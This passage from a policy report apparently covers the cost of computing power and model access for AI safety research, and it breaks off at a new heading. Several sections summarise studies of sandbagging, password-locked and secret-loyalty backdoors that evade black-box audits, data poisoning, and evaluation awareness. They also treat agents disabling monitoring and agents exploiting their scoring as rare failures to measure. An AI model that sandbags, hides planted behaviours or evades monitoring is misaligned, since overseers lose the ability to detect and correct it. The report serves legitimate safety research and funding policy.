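Researchers also need several runs to compare methods fairly, since chance affects how each model turns out. Comparing two methods with three runs each would cost about $118,000 for models with 8 billion parameters. That is a fifth of an average Alignment Project grant, so a government could afford many such comparisons. At 400 billion parameters, a single run would cost about twice as much as the Alignment Project's whole first round of 60 grants, and would produce only one model, with nothing to compare it with. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million in September for a centre to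 run its national AI research resource, which is about half the cost of that single run.

The $74 million excludes staff, data and failed runs. The hourly price is also only a guide, since anyone who needs thousands of linked chips for months will probably have to negotiate a contract. The leading companies could still easily afford it. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). At that rate, the company spends $74 million about every 16 hours.

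### Tests for rare failures

Large monitoring tests are harder to price. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that some safety research needs a lot of computing power, for experiments beforehand or for monitoring models in use, but gives no cost estimate.

The bill could be large when researchers study rare behavior. Suppose an agent tries to switch off its monitoring once in every 100,000 sessions. Researchers would need about 300,000 sessions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once. If each session lasted an hour and cost $4, as in Chen's experiment, the sessions alone would cost about $1.2 million.

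A second model then has to read the results. Reading takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If each session produced a million tokens, an 8-billion-parameter monitor could read them all for about $10,000. A 400-billion-parameter monitor would cost about $490,000 and might catch things the small one missed. Researchers can save money by designing situations that make the failure more likely, but they then learn less about how often it happens in ordinary use. AI companies have an advantage because their customers already pay for millions of real sessions.

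### What researchers can use

Most academics have far less computing power than the larger experiments need. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined conference papers from 2022 to 2024 about large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 of the first authors. Accepted papers typically used four graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that includes the H100, and the typical project lasted about four months. One training run of an 8-billion-parameter model on four H100s would take more than half that time. Only 13 percent of the papers were about training models from scratch, and those used significantly more GPUs.

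Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Most of them could not afford even a $20,000 training run without a grant.

Published papers also understate how much computing power research uses. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with their authors' answers in the survey and found that 46 percent of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Some had run experiments that they left out. A grant based on the published figure would not cover failed experiments.

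The research that the shortage prevents is harder to measure, partly because academics switch to other projects. Researchers who ran an earlier survey told AIhub that academics without much computing power had already moved to subfields and projects that needed little, and so were less worried about access than policymakers assumed. A doctoral student who would have compared training methods may write a new benchmark instead, and the comparison that never started will not appear in a survey of published papers. The same researchers accepted that more computing power could make new problems solvable.

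Giving researchers more chips would not necessarily produce better work. Hao and colleagues found only a modest link between the number of GPUs and citations, though the link was stronger for total computing power. For research on language processing, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Both results are weak evidence about safety research, where a useful method may attract few citations. Well-equipped laboratories also tend to have more money and better-known staff, which makes the contribution of the chips hard to isolate.

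Researchers outside universities can sometimes get more computing power through company programmes. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety fellows receive about $15,000 a month in computing credits. That would keep seven H100s running continuously, nearly twice what a typical academic can use. Researchers in industry also complain of shortages. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) that his team's main complaint was wanting more GPUs. If Nvidia cannot supply its own researchers with enough chips, a university with a new grant may also have to wait for them.

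### Cheaper models and bigger bills

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to about 5-fold a year two years later.

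Other estimates of the yearly fall in prices, cited in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about 3-fold on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold for tokens at some levels of performance. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article suggested that prices have fallen partly because investors are in effect subsidising users by covering AI companies' losses. A benchmark question is also much simpler than a research project, which needs retries and human checking.

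Safety researchers benefit from falling prices if last year's level of capability is good enough for them. If the price of that capability falls 13-fold a year, a test that costs $100,000 now would cost less than $8,000 in a year. But *The Price of Progress* finds that running frontier models becomes 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, so repeating the test on next year's best model could cost between $300,000 and $1.8 million.

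Cheaper agents can also raise total spending, because researchers run more of them. A laboratory that replaces one agent with 100 will spend more even if the price per agent falls 13-fold. AI companies' spending fits this pattern. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing about 4-fold a year and OpenAI's about 3-fold. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring.

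Training from scratch gains least from the falling price of capability. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens will still need 9.6 × 10²¹ operations next year, and chips have not been getting steadily cheaper to rent. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices had risen 40 percent, and attributed the rise to demand for Anthropic's models, demand for open models, and demand from newly funded AI companies. Newer chips do not always save money. At the November prices, a B200 must do more than 3.2 times as much work as an H100 to be better value.

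A three-year grant should therefore budget for tokens and chip-hours separately. By the third year, a fixed sum for tokens could buy far more use of a model as capable as today's, which affects when to spend the money. The same sum for chips could buy fewer training runs than the researchers planned.

### Whether small-model results carry over

Small experiments help frontier safety only if their results hold for much bigger models. The evidence so far is mixed, and two experiments by Anthropic researchers and their collaborators seem at first to contradict each other.

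In the April 2026 experiment, Anthropic had nine agents look for better ways to train a strong model using answers from a weaker one. This imitates the problem people would face supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weaker one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents, working with models of at most 4 billion parameters, reached 0.97 after five more days. But when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic cautioned that it had tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method.

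Four months later, Chen and colleagues had more success with agents whose fixes still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. One likely reason is that these agents had to improve on three to five safety benchmarks at once, and scored zero overall if they failed to improve on even one. When the researchers let agents work on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The April agents had only one score to raise, and Anthropic thought they tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given. Broader tests may therefore prevent some failures to generalise, and they take much less computing power than bigger models.

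However, the August experiment covered only a modest range of model sizes. The agents developed their fixes on models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. A model 4.7 times as large as the biggest of these would have only about 33 billion, a twelfth as many as the 400-billion-parameter model in the table.

The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 agents work on a commercial model, an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In 60 hours, the agents closed 65 percent of its safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released. This is good evidence that automated research can work at that scale, but the agents tried more than 50 solutions on the large model itself, so the test reveals little about whether a fix from a 2-billion-parameter model would have worked there.

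*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) reports a cautionary result from outside safety research. An agent trying to improve the design of AI models ran into "cross-scale anti-transfer", where changes that helped at one model size hurt at another. The evidence comes from a single run, and the researchers acknowledge that their procedure may explain part of the result.

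Whether a result from a small model carries over to a larger one probably depends on the failure being studied. Small models flatter their users and can be jailbroken, so researchers can at least develop fixes for these problems cheaply. But they can't use a model that is unable to complete a long software project to study how an agent might secretly sabotage one. Falling prices help, because cheap models eventually gain abilities that only frontier models used to have. Academics can then study those abilities, though by then the companies are working on newer models.

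Checking a fine-tuning method on a big model can be inexpensive. The fix for the early Opus model used about 2,400 training examples. If each were 1,000 tokens long, training a 400-billion-parameter model on them would take about four chip-hours of computation. Adjusting all the parameters takes much more memory than running the model and might require 80 H100s, but renting those for a day would cost less than $6,000. A government could pay to check every promising result from a small model this way. It could rent the chips from any large cloud provider, but it would need a developer's permission to use a frontier model's weights.

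## How governments supply computing power

Governments can give researchers time on a publicly owned machine, credits to spend with a cloud or AI company, or cash. These options differ in who loses when prices change. After the 40 percent rise in H100 rental prices by spring 2026, a researcher with 10,000 hours on a public machine would still have had all of them, because the government had already bought the chips. A researcher with cloud credits of the same value would have lost 29 percent of their computing time. Cash would also have bought less computing time, but the researcher could have looked for a cheaper supplier or hired an engineer.

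### Publicly owned machines

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers and companies free time on two supercomputers. The larger one, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips closely related to the H100, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Running continuously, they would provide about 48 million chip-hours a year. Newcomers can apply at any time to UKRI, the country's main research funder. Its *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* offers them up to 10,000 chip-hours to use within three months, enough to train one 8-billion-parameter model.

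Bigger projects have to wait for a call for applications. The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered 8 million chip-hours, with 50,000 to 1.4 million for each project. Renting 1.4 million chip-hours would cost about $4.1 million, three times the largest grant from the Alignment Project. But the award includes no money for salaries.

Each applicant to that call reviews up to five competing proposals, and anyone who doesn't finish on time is disqualified. Officials then sort the proposals into three tiers and, if necessary, draw lots within the top and middle ones. The call closed on 17 July and projects could start from 24 August, so the wait could be as short as five weeks. Using applicants as reviewers saves the time needed to recruit outside experts, but a safety proposal could be reviewed by people who work on fusion or drug discovery.

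Demand for government-supplied computing power in the UK far exceeds supply. Isambard-AI supported about 1,000 projects in its first year, and every call attracted more requests than it could meet, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that the government's programme for start-ups received over 200 applications in three months. The applicants asked for more than 67 million chip-hours, or about 17 months of Isambard-AI's full capacity. In the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the government promises over £1 billion to expand the AI Research Resource (AIRR) twenty-fold by 2030.

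The European Union buys supercomputers jointly with member states through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. It had 30,324 GPUs in operation in January 2026 and expected another 27,104, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). A company that already knows how to use a supercomputer can get approval for up to 50,000 GPU-hours in four working days, according to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*. Scientists apply by deadlines about two months apart and may wait another month for access (EuroHPC JU, 2025). A university safety team that just missed a deadline could therefore wait three months, while a safety start-up might get access the same week. This difference is deliberate, as the access routes are designed to put start-ups and smaller firms first, according to EUSPA (2026), the EU's space agency.

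Canada publishes the clearest figures on unmet demand. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which coordinates the country's academic computers, granted 31 percent of the GPU capacity that researchers requested for 2025, up from 21 percent the year before. Based on the Alliance's estimate of what the computers cost to buy and run, meeting every request would have cost about C$35 million more. Volunteer academics score each proposal, and technical staff check whether the request makes sense.

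The true shortage is probably smaller, because the Alliance finds that most applicants ask for more GPU time than they use. It also awarded only 70 percent of its GPU capacity through the competition. Researchers without an award can use spare capacity, but their jobs have lower priority.

### Credits from companies

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) combines public computers with company donations. Its pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the pilot, which has 28 private contributors, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. Researchers might get time on Nvidia H100s or less common AI chips, or credits for an API, which lets their software send requests to a company's model. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR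 Pilot for AI Research* lists API credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.

America's NAIRR has a total capacity of about 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, according to an NSF figure given in Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*. Britain claims 21 "AI exaFLOPS" for AIRR, but that figure is probably for a faster, less precise kind of arithmetic. If each of Isambard-AI's chips ran at the H100's theoretical 10¹⁵ operations a second, together they would reach only about 5 exaFLOPS, so the two programmes may be closer in size than the published figures suggest.

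In July 2026, the UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered about 20 small and medium-sized firms cloud credits worth up to £400,000 each, to spend with approved suppliers. Applications were open for a week, and the winners were due to start in August. Officials planned to score each project partly on additionality, meaning what difference the support would make. If too many firms applied, officials would drop that test, filter on national benefit and deliverability alone, and then hold a ballot.

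The UK government announced up to £5 million in credits from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for the Alignment Project. An equal split among 60 projects would give each £83,000, enough for about 38,000 H100 hours at the November price. The AI Security Institute instead agrees a mixture of cash, credits and expert help with each team, so theorists need not receive computing power they can't use. Credits also cost Amazon less than their face value, which includes its profit margin, and they encourage researchers to build their software on Amazon's systems.

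Companies also offer similar support independently of governments. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for fine-tuning models, to people doing safety research on open-weight models. Suggested topics include safeguards that survive further training and early signs that a model is learning to exploit its scoring system. The maximum grant is less than half the average AWS share, but it could in principle cover the model training for 100 searches like Chen and colleagues', at about $500 each, if Tinker's prices were similar. The same amount would pay for only two training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch, and Tinker credits cannot be used for that.

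### Cash and refunds

Canada's C$300 million AI Compute Access Fund is the closest thing to cash for computing power. A company picks its own cloud supplier, pays the bill and claims part of it back. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Program Guide* (2025) sets the refund at up to two-thirds for Canadian suppliers and half for foreign ones, with foreign costs no longer eligible from April 2027. A firm that spends C$300,000 with Canadian suppliers can get up to C$200,000 back, but needs the full C$300,000 upfront. The ministry fixes the funding when it makes an offer, so the company probably bears most of any later price rise.

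Only companies with fewer than 500 staff can lead a bid, and they need revenue or substantial investment. A university or safety nonprofit can take part only as a partner in a company's bid. The ministry aimed to decide within 60 to 90 business days of the July 2025 deadline, or about four months at most. The Government of Canada (2026) announced the first 44 awards, worth C$66 million, more than nine months after that deadline. Companies may have heard privately before then, but a start-up could not safely sign a large cloud contract before knowing the result.

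An ordinary research grant is more flexible than an allocation of computing time. Alignment Project money can pay for salaries, cloud bills or other research expenses, and a team can change its plans if its experiments need fewer chips than expected. The project's reviewers took longer than those for the British computing call, but they were also deciding whether to fund people for a year or more.

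### A million dollars spent three ways

Isambard-AI cost £225 million, or about $55,000 per chip, including supporting infrastructure. If electricity and staff add 40 percent over a five-year life, $1 million buys about 13 chips and runs them for that period. The value of those chips depends on utilisation, the share of time they spend on researchers' work.

| How the $1 million is spent | Time it buys | Cost per hour | 8-billion-parameter training runs |
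|---|---|---|---|
| Owned chips, 80% utilisation | 452,000 chip-hours | $2.21 | 67 |
| Owned chips, 50% utilisation | 283,000 chip-hours | $3.54 | 42 |
| Rented H100s | 339,000 chip-hours | $2.95 | 50 |
| API credits | 34,000 agent-hours | $29 | None |

Owning chips is cheaper than renting them if they are busy more than about 60 percent of the time. A national machine with a long queue should be that busy, though in Canada people who asked for chips did not always use them. A single research group would find it much harder to keep its chips busy, since they sit idle while it writes papers.

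The calculation depends on future rental prices. If rents fell by a quarter, renting would cost the same as owning chips at 80 percent utilisation. A government that buys chips is therefore relying on rents staying high, as they did in 2026. Owned chips also provide computing time gradually, at about 90,000 chip-hours a year for this budget, whereas a researcher with $1 million for rentals could spend it all in one month.

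API credits are the only option in the table that lets researchers use a company's closed frontier model, but researchers cannot use them to train a model from scratch. The table uses *Athanor*'s cost for an active agent. At Chen and colleagues' figure of $4 an hour, the same credits would last 250,000 hours.

### What goes wrong

Waiting for computing power can take longer than the research itself. Canada's main academic competition happens once a year, and SHARCNET, an Ontario computing consortium, gives the latest deadline as 3 November 2026. A student who has an idea that December must use spare capacity or wait for the next competition. Since the typical project in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted about four months, the student could finish a different project before the next deadline. Delay is especially harmful for safety researchers who want to study a newly released model, because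 a newer one may replace it before they start. British projects can also be delayed after approval, because the government reserves the right to pause them for urgent national needs.

Chips also age quickly. In July 2025 the UK government warned that most of its public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. The government had expected Dawn, a Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel chips, to start running around the end of 2023. Its *AI Research Resource* no longer lists Dawn among the current AIRR machines and names Zenith as the Cambridge computer. If Isambard-AI lasted three years instead of five, its cost at 80 percent utilisation would rise to about $3.26 an hour, more than the cost of renting.

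The type of chip can matter as much as its age. Researchers write most AI software for Nvidia hardware first, but public machines often use other chips. Some EuroHPC machines use AMD chips, and NAIRR offers several specialised designs. A team may have to use part of a three-month allocation getting its code to work on them.

Credits avoid the problem of ageing hardware because the supplier replaces it, but they tie researchers to that supplier. AWS credits can't be used at Google, and Tinker credits work only with Tinker. When the credits run out, a team must either pay to stay or spend time moving its data and code. The think tank interface found that European start-ups welcomed free public computing if they could switch easily between it and commercial clouds. Canada's refund lets companies choose their supplier but doesn't cover data transfer fees, which are one of the costs of leaving.

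A public supercomputer also does not come with a frontier model. Researchers can use it to run open-weight models or train their own, and the safety work on Isambard-AI shows how much they can learn that way. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a study by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden vulnerability in a model and that the model's size made little difference. Geodesic Research worked with UK AISI to train models on invented stories about good and bad AI systems. Stories about deceptive AI made the models behave worse, while favourable stories made them behave better, even when they made up only 0.1 percent of the training data.

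Both teams needed to control the training data, so a finished commercial model would have been of little use. Neither could have repeated the work at frontier scale, because training one 400-billion-parameter model would take more than half of Isambard-AI's annual output. More chips also would not help someone find out whether a particular company's unreleased model is deceptive.

### Whether to reserve a share for safety

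None of these British, American, European or Canadian programmes publishes the share of its computing power that goes to AI safety. Two of the ten projects in Bristol's article were about safety, but the university chose all ten as success stories, so they are weak evidence about the other 990 or so. NSF's examples of NAIRR projects include the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers examine the inner workings of large models, and a study of attacks on AI coding assistants. "Engineering, Safety, and Trustworthy AI" was one of six project tracks at the NAIRR Pilot's 2026 meeting, but that category is too broad to measure safety's share.

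Britain comes closest to reserving computing power for safety research. Its roadmap guarantees UK AISI a dedicated allocation, which the institute can divide as it likes, but does not specify a percentage. Safety researchers outside government have no such guarantee. The 2026 open access call named six priority areas, including quantum technology and fusion energy but not AI safety. An independent team could describe its work as "AI for scientific discovery" or find a partner at UK AISI, as Geodesic did.

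Reserving public computing power for safety research would correct a bias in how governments choose projects. Reviewers who must reward national benefit will tend to give lower scores to research whose benefits go to every country, for the same reason that companies underfund it. In Gan's model of how one developer should divide its computing power, safety knowledge gained early reduces all later risk, which is a reason to act early. Governments already reserve public computing power for other purposes. Sovereign AI has its own share of AIRR for start-ups, and OpenEuroLLM (2025), a project to build European language models, received over 10 million GPU-hours through a special strategic award.

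An advantage of open competition is that safety teams must show they can use the chips better than researchers in other fields, such as cancer research. The Canadian Alliance judges each project on its merits and notes that important research may need little computing power, as is true of alignment theory. Guaranteeing safety research a share of computing time could attract weak proposals or ones relabelled as safety work. It would probably also worsen the Alliance's problem with inflated requests, because applicants would know that nobody outside their field could compete for the hours.

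Reserving five percent of Isambard-AI would provide about 2.4 million chip-hours a year, worth $7 million at the November rental price. That is slightly more than AWS's entire contribution to the Alignment Project, and it would recur every year. Using all of those hours would take 48 projects at 50,000 hours each, while the Alignment Project funded only 60 projects worldwide, many of them theoretical.

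A British reserve could start at 1 or 2 percent and grow if good proposals used it up. Officials could return unclaimed hours to the general queue each month, so other researchers would lose little if safety teams did not need them. Officials would also learn how much demand there is, which nobody can tell from the figures they publish now.

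## What model access safety researchers need and what they get

What outsiders can learn about a frontier model depends on what its developer lets them see and do. Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so even a researcher with unlimited time on Isambard-AI could not examine its internal workings.

### Levels of access

With black-box access, a researcher can only send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access lets the researcher inspect or change the model's weights and internal activity. Researchers call access between these two "grey-box", but they draw the lines differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) counts fine-tuning as white-box access, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026)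 counts most of it as grey-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies "grey-box" to an investigator who has a chatbot's logs but cannot see inside the model. Describing what a researcher can do is easier than relying on these labels.

| Access | A question it can answer | A question that needs the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Public black-box use | How often does the product agree to write malware? | Could the model write it if the safeguards failed? |
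| Safeguards removed | How much could the model help a criminal who got past them? | Is the model doing worse on the test than it could? |
| Fine-tuning | Does a little training bring out a hidden skill? | Does the model recognise tests without mentioning it? |
| Probabilities and internal activity | Which internal patterns accompany a false answer? | Can another team repeat the work after the company retires the model? |
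| Full weights | Does the result hold up years later? | Did somebody plant the behaviour during training? |
| Training data and records | Where did the behaviour come from? | Does the company's newest, unreleased model share it? |
| Unreleased models | Could AI agents inside the company evade its monitoring? | No access can show how a model that does not exist yet will behave |

Testing a public chatbot means testing the model and its filters together. If the chatbot refuses to write malware, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill, was trained to refuse or never received the request because a filter blocked it. Filters can also hinder research. In September 2026, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistake legitimate work for misuse, and it initially limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets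 cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A company can avoid these problems by switching off the filters and supplying a "helpful-only" model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests.

Even a helpful-only model may do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning can expose this, because training on one or two correct examples may bring out a skill the model already has but is unlikely to teach it a difficult new one.

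Researchers need far fewer samples if they can read a model's output probabilities. If a model answers "yes" to a dangerous request once in 10,000 tries, a researcher who sees only the answers needs about 30,000 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a "yes". A researcher who can read the probability of each possible next word sees 0.0001 for "yes" after a single query. For longer answers, the researcher has to multiply the probabilities of successive words, and the result covers only one exact wording.

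Researchers can study a model closely without having a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement that lets outsiders run any analysis they like on a company's servers but not copy the model. All ten techniques they list for studying the model itself would still work. A copy mainly gives researchers independence, because the company can't withdraw it or watch their experiments.

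Training records include internal test results and versions of the model saved during training, which help researchers find when a behaviour first appeared. Access to unreleased models is separate, because a company can let outsiders chat with its newest model without showing them anything else about it.

### What black-box tests miss

Casper and colleagues based their 2024 argument on existing research. A language model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter and can miss a behaviour with a rare trigger. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying fault.

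Later experiments have tested this. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) studied models that had undergone safety training or "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Some attacks that altered the models' weights or internal activity helped predict how well the models would withstand new prompt-based attacks. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) tested for bias by changing how a model represents a concept internally, and often found substantial bias where ordinary prompts had shown little.

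The most realistic test so far is a game run by UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which hid their ability on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 working hours to find those two using prompts, transcripts and some readings of internal activity. It caught one, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three honest models. With 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, it classified two of the five models correctly, still fewer than coin tosses would get right on average.

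Fine-tuning was much better at restoring hidden skills than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on a single correct answer to the test restored both sandbagging models to full performance, but it also improved some of the honest ones. An evaluator assessing how dangerous a model could be may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may restore skills more easily in a password-locked model than in one that underperforms for its own reasons.

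Training data can matter even more. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small open-weight models to encourage violence or sabotage on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did so in about 70 percent of conversations that met the condition and almost never when the politician was someone else. Five black-box techniques found nothing, even when the auditors knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, success rates ranged from zero to 17 percent. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data could identify planted examples even when they made up about 3 percent of the data, though less precisely than at higher concentrations. Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box tools, so their result supports access to training data more than access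 to weights.

The evidence for reading internal activity is weaker. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat, it found the behaviour 35.5 percent of the time. This rose to 58 percent with its best tool, which had another model write many varied text openings for the suspect model to continue. That method is black-box, but an ordinary chat window does not offer it. Tools for reading or altering internal activity helped on some of the easier models, but one meant to make models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 percent.

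Part of the trouble was the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which often failed to use a tool or to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives some reason to think a stronger investigator might get more out of the white-box tools. When Astra read the weights of small language models as plain text, without running them, it flagged a model poisoned during training ten times out of ten and one poisoned by later fine-tuning seven times out of ten, but it never worked out what the malicious changes did.

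In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), frontier models audited small networks that predict medical outcomes. Running calculations helped them, but seeing the weights did not. This is probably weak evidence about audits of frontier models themselves, because an auditor can test a small medical network, unlike a frontier model, on a good share of its possible inputs.

A newer problem for black-box testing is that models often recognise a test and may behave differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for this reason. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) addressed the problem in an open-weight model by suppressing the internal activity linked to recognising tests. The model's self-preservation score hardly changed, which suggests the original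 measurement was sound. The study left an ambiguous case, Claude Haiku 4.5, for future work. An outsider could not run the same check on that model through Anthropic's public service.

Prompts can sometimes replace access to a model's internals. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to print a marker when it recognised a test. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated nearly eliminated the marker, and worked better than altering its internal activity. Such a prompt might not convince a more capable model.

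The experiments give good reason to let researchers fine-tune models and access training data. Reading a model's internal activity is promising but less proven. Black-box tests remain indispensable because they measure what a system does, whatever its design. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats them as the minimum for any audit for that reason.

Petri, an open-source black-box tool, has become part of routine safety testing. One AI model simulates situations for the model under test, and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and UK AISI uses it to test for sabotage. Sheshadri and colleagues found that Petri complements ordinary chat. Their agent detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs when it had Petri's transcripts and in 17 when it did not, but did worse with Petri on some other behaviours.

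### What companies offer

Safety researchers can most easily get credit for using public models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), a comparison of AI companies, puts Anthropic's usual award at $1,000, though some are larger. At *Athanor*'s rate of $29 an hour, $1,000 pays for about 34 hours of active agent work. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* says recipients get no access to unreleased models and no exemption from the usage policy. OpenAI has a similar scheme and particularly welcomes researchers with little money or institutional support.

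Fellowships offer more time and money but not necessarily deeper access. Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 fellows in its first group, who would work full-time for six months with mentors from the company. Fellows developed Petri, and several of the researchers behind *AuditBench* took part in the programme. OpenAI's first safety fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and requires fellows to produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper or dataset. They receive a stipend and API credits but cannot use internal systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*.

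A few organisations can test models before release, but they usually have little time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies deception by AI models, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses but usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. In Taylor's game, the second team's 160 hours was one week's work for four people.

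METR obtained the broadest access on record for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it use their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning and ask how the companies used AI internally. None of the four could veto the report, although earlier agreements had given companies approval over certain evaluations. But each could redact its own information or withdraw without METR telling anyone. METR also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and did not consider central, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies.

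A METR researcher describes the process on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to show in advance how each question related to the risk of a misaligned model, so it could not make open-ended requests, such as asking a company to describe its training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss them. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

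Other programmes restrict publication more tightly. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants, who look for ways round the company's safeguards, to sign a non-disclosure agreement and get permission before revealing even flaws that have been fixed. Secrecy is reasonable while an attack still works, but academics need to publish, and other developers' models may have the same flaw.

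In November 2026, OpenAI announced a pilot to place outside evaluators in the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them "employee level" access, but the pilot looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access is often limited to black-box use and still depends on the developer's discretion. Companies can therefore narrow or end any of these arrangements when they like.

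### Open-weight models as a substitute

Researchers who need more than this usually turn to open-weight models, which anyone may download. Taylor, Sheshadri and their colleagues worked with Meta's Llama 3.3. *TamperBench* (2026) puts the best open-weight models only several months behind closed ones.

The largest open models need more chips than most academics can rent, but remote services spread the cost over many users. The National Deep Inference Fabric does this for interpretability, and Tinker does it for fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab suggests using Tinker to test whether removing hazardous training data makes a model less dangerous, or whether the model can relearn those abilities from the remaining data. Google DeepMind has also released a large set of interpretability tools, which it compares to a microscope, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

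Some findings from open models should carry over to closed models better than others. If an audit can't find a secret loyalty in a small open model, nobody should rely on it to find one in a stronger model. General facts about training also have a good chance of carrying over, especially if they hold for several kinds of model. Anthropic's fellows found that a model trained on number sequences written by an owl-loving model came to prefer owls too, but only if both started from the same base model. Outsiders could discover such an effect with open models, and a company could then check for it in its own models.

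Measurements of one model don't carry over to others. Researchers can learn almost nothing about how often Claude deceives users from the rate at which Llama does, because the two were trained differently, and a pattern of internal activity found in one may not exist in the other. Researchers also can't use an open model to check whether OpenAI's filters work. Tests on models with deliberately planted faults may not show how hard accidental faults are to find, since those may be easier or harder to detect.

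Researchers could also lose open-weight models as a substitute. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Once a developer has released the weights, it can't withdraw them or make users install better safeguards. That is a serious argument, though both companies would profit if governments restricted their open competitors. Any such restriction would need an exception for research, or safety researchers would lose the most capable models they can fully inspect.

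### Models that stay inside the company

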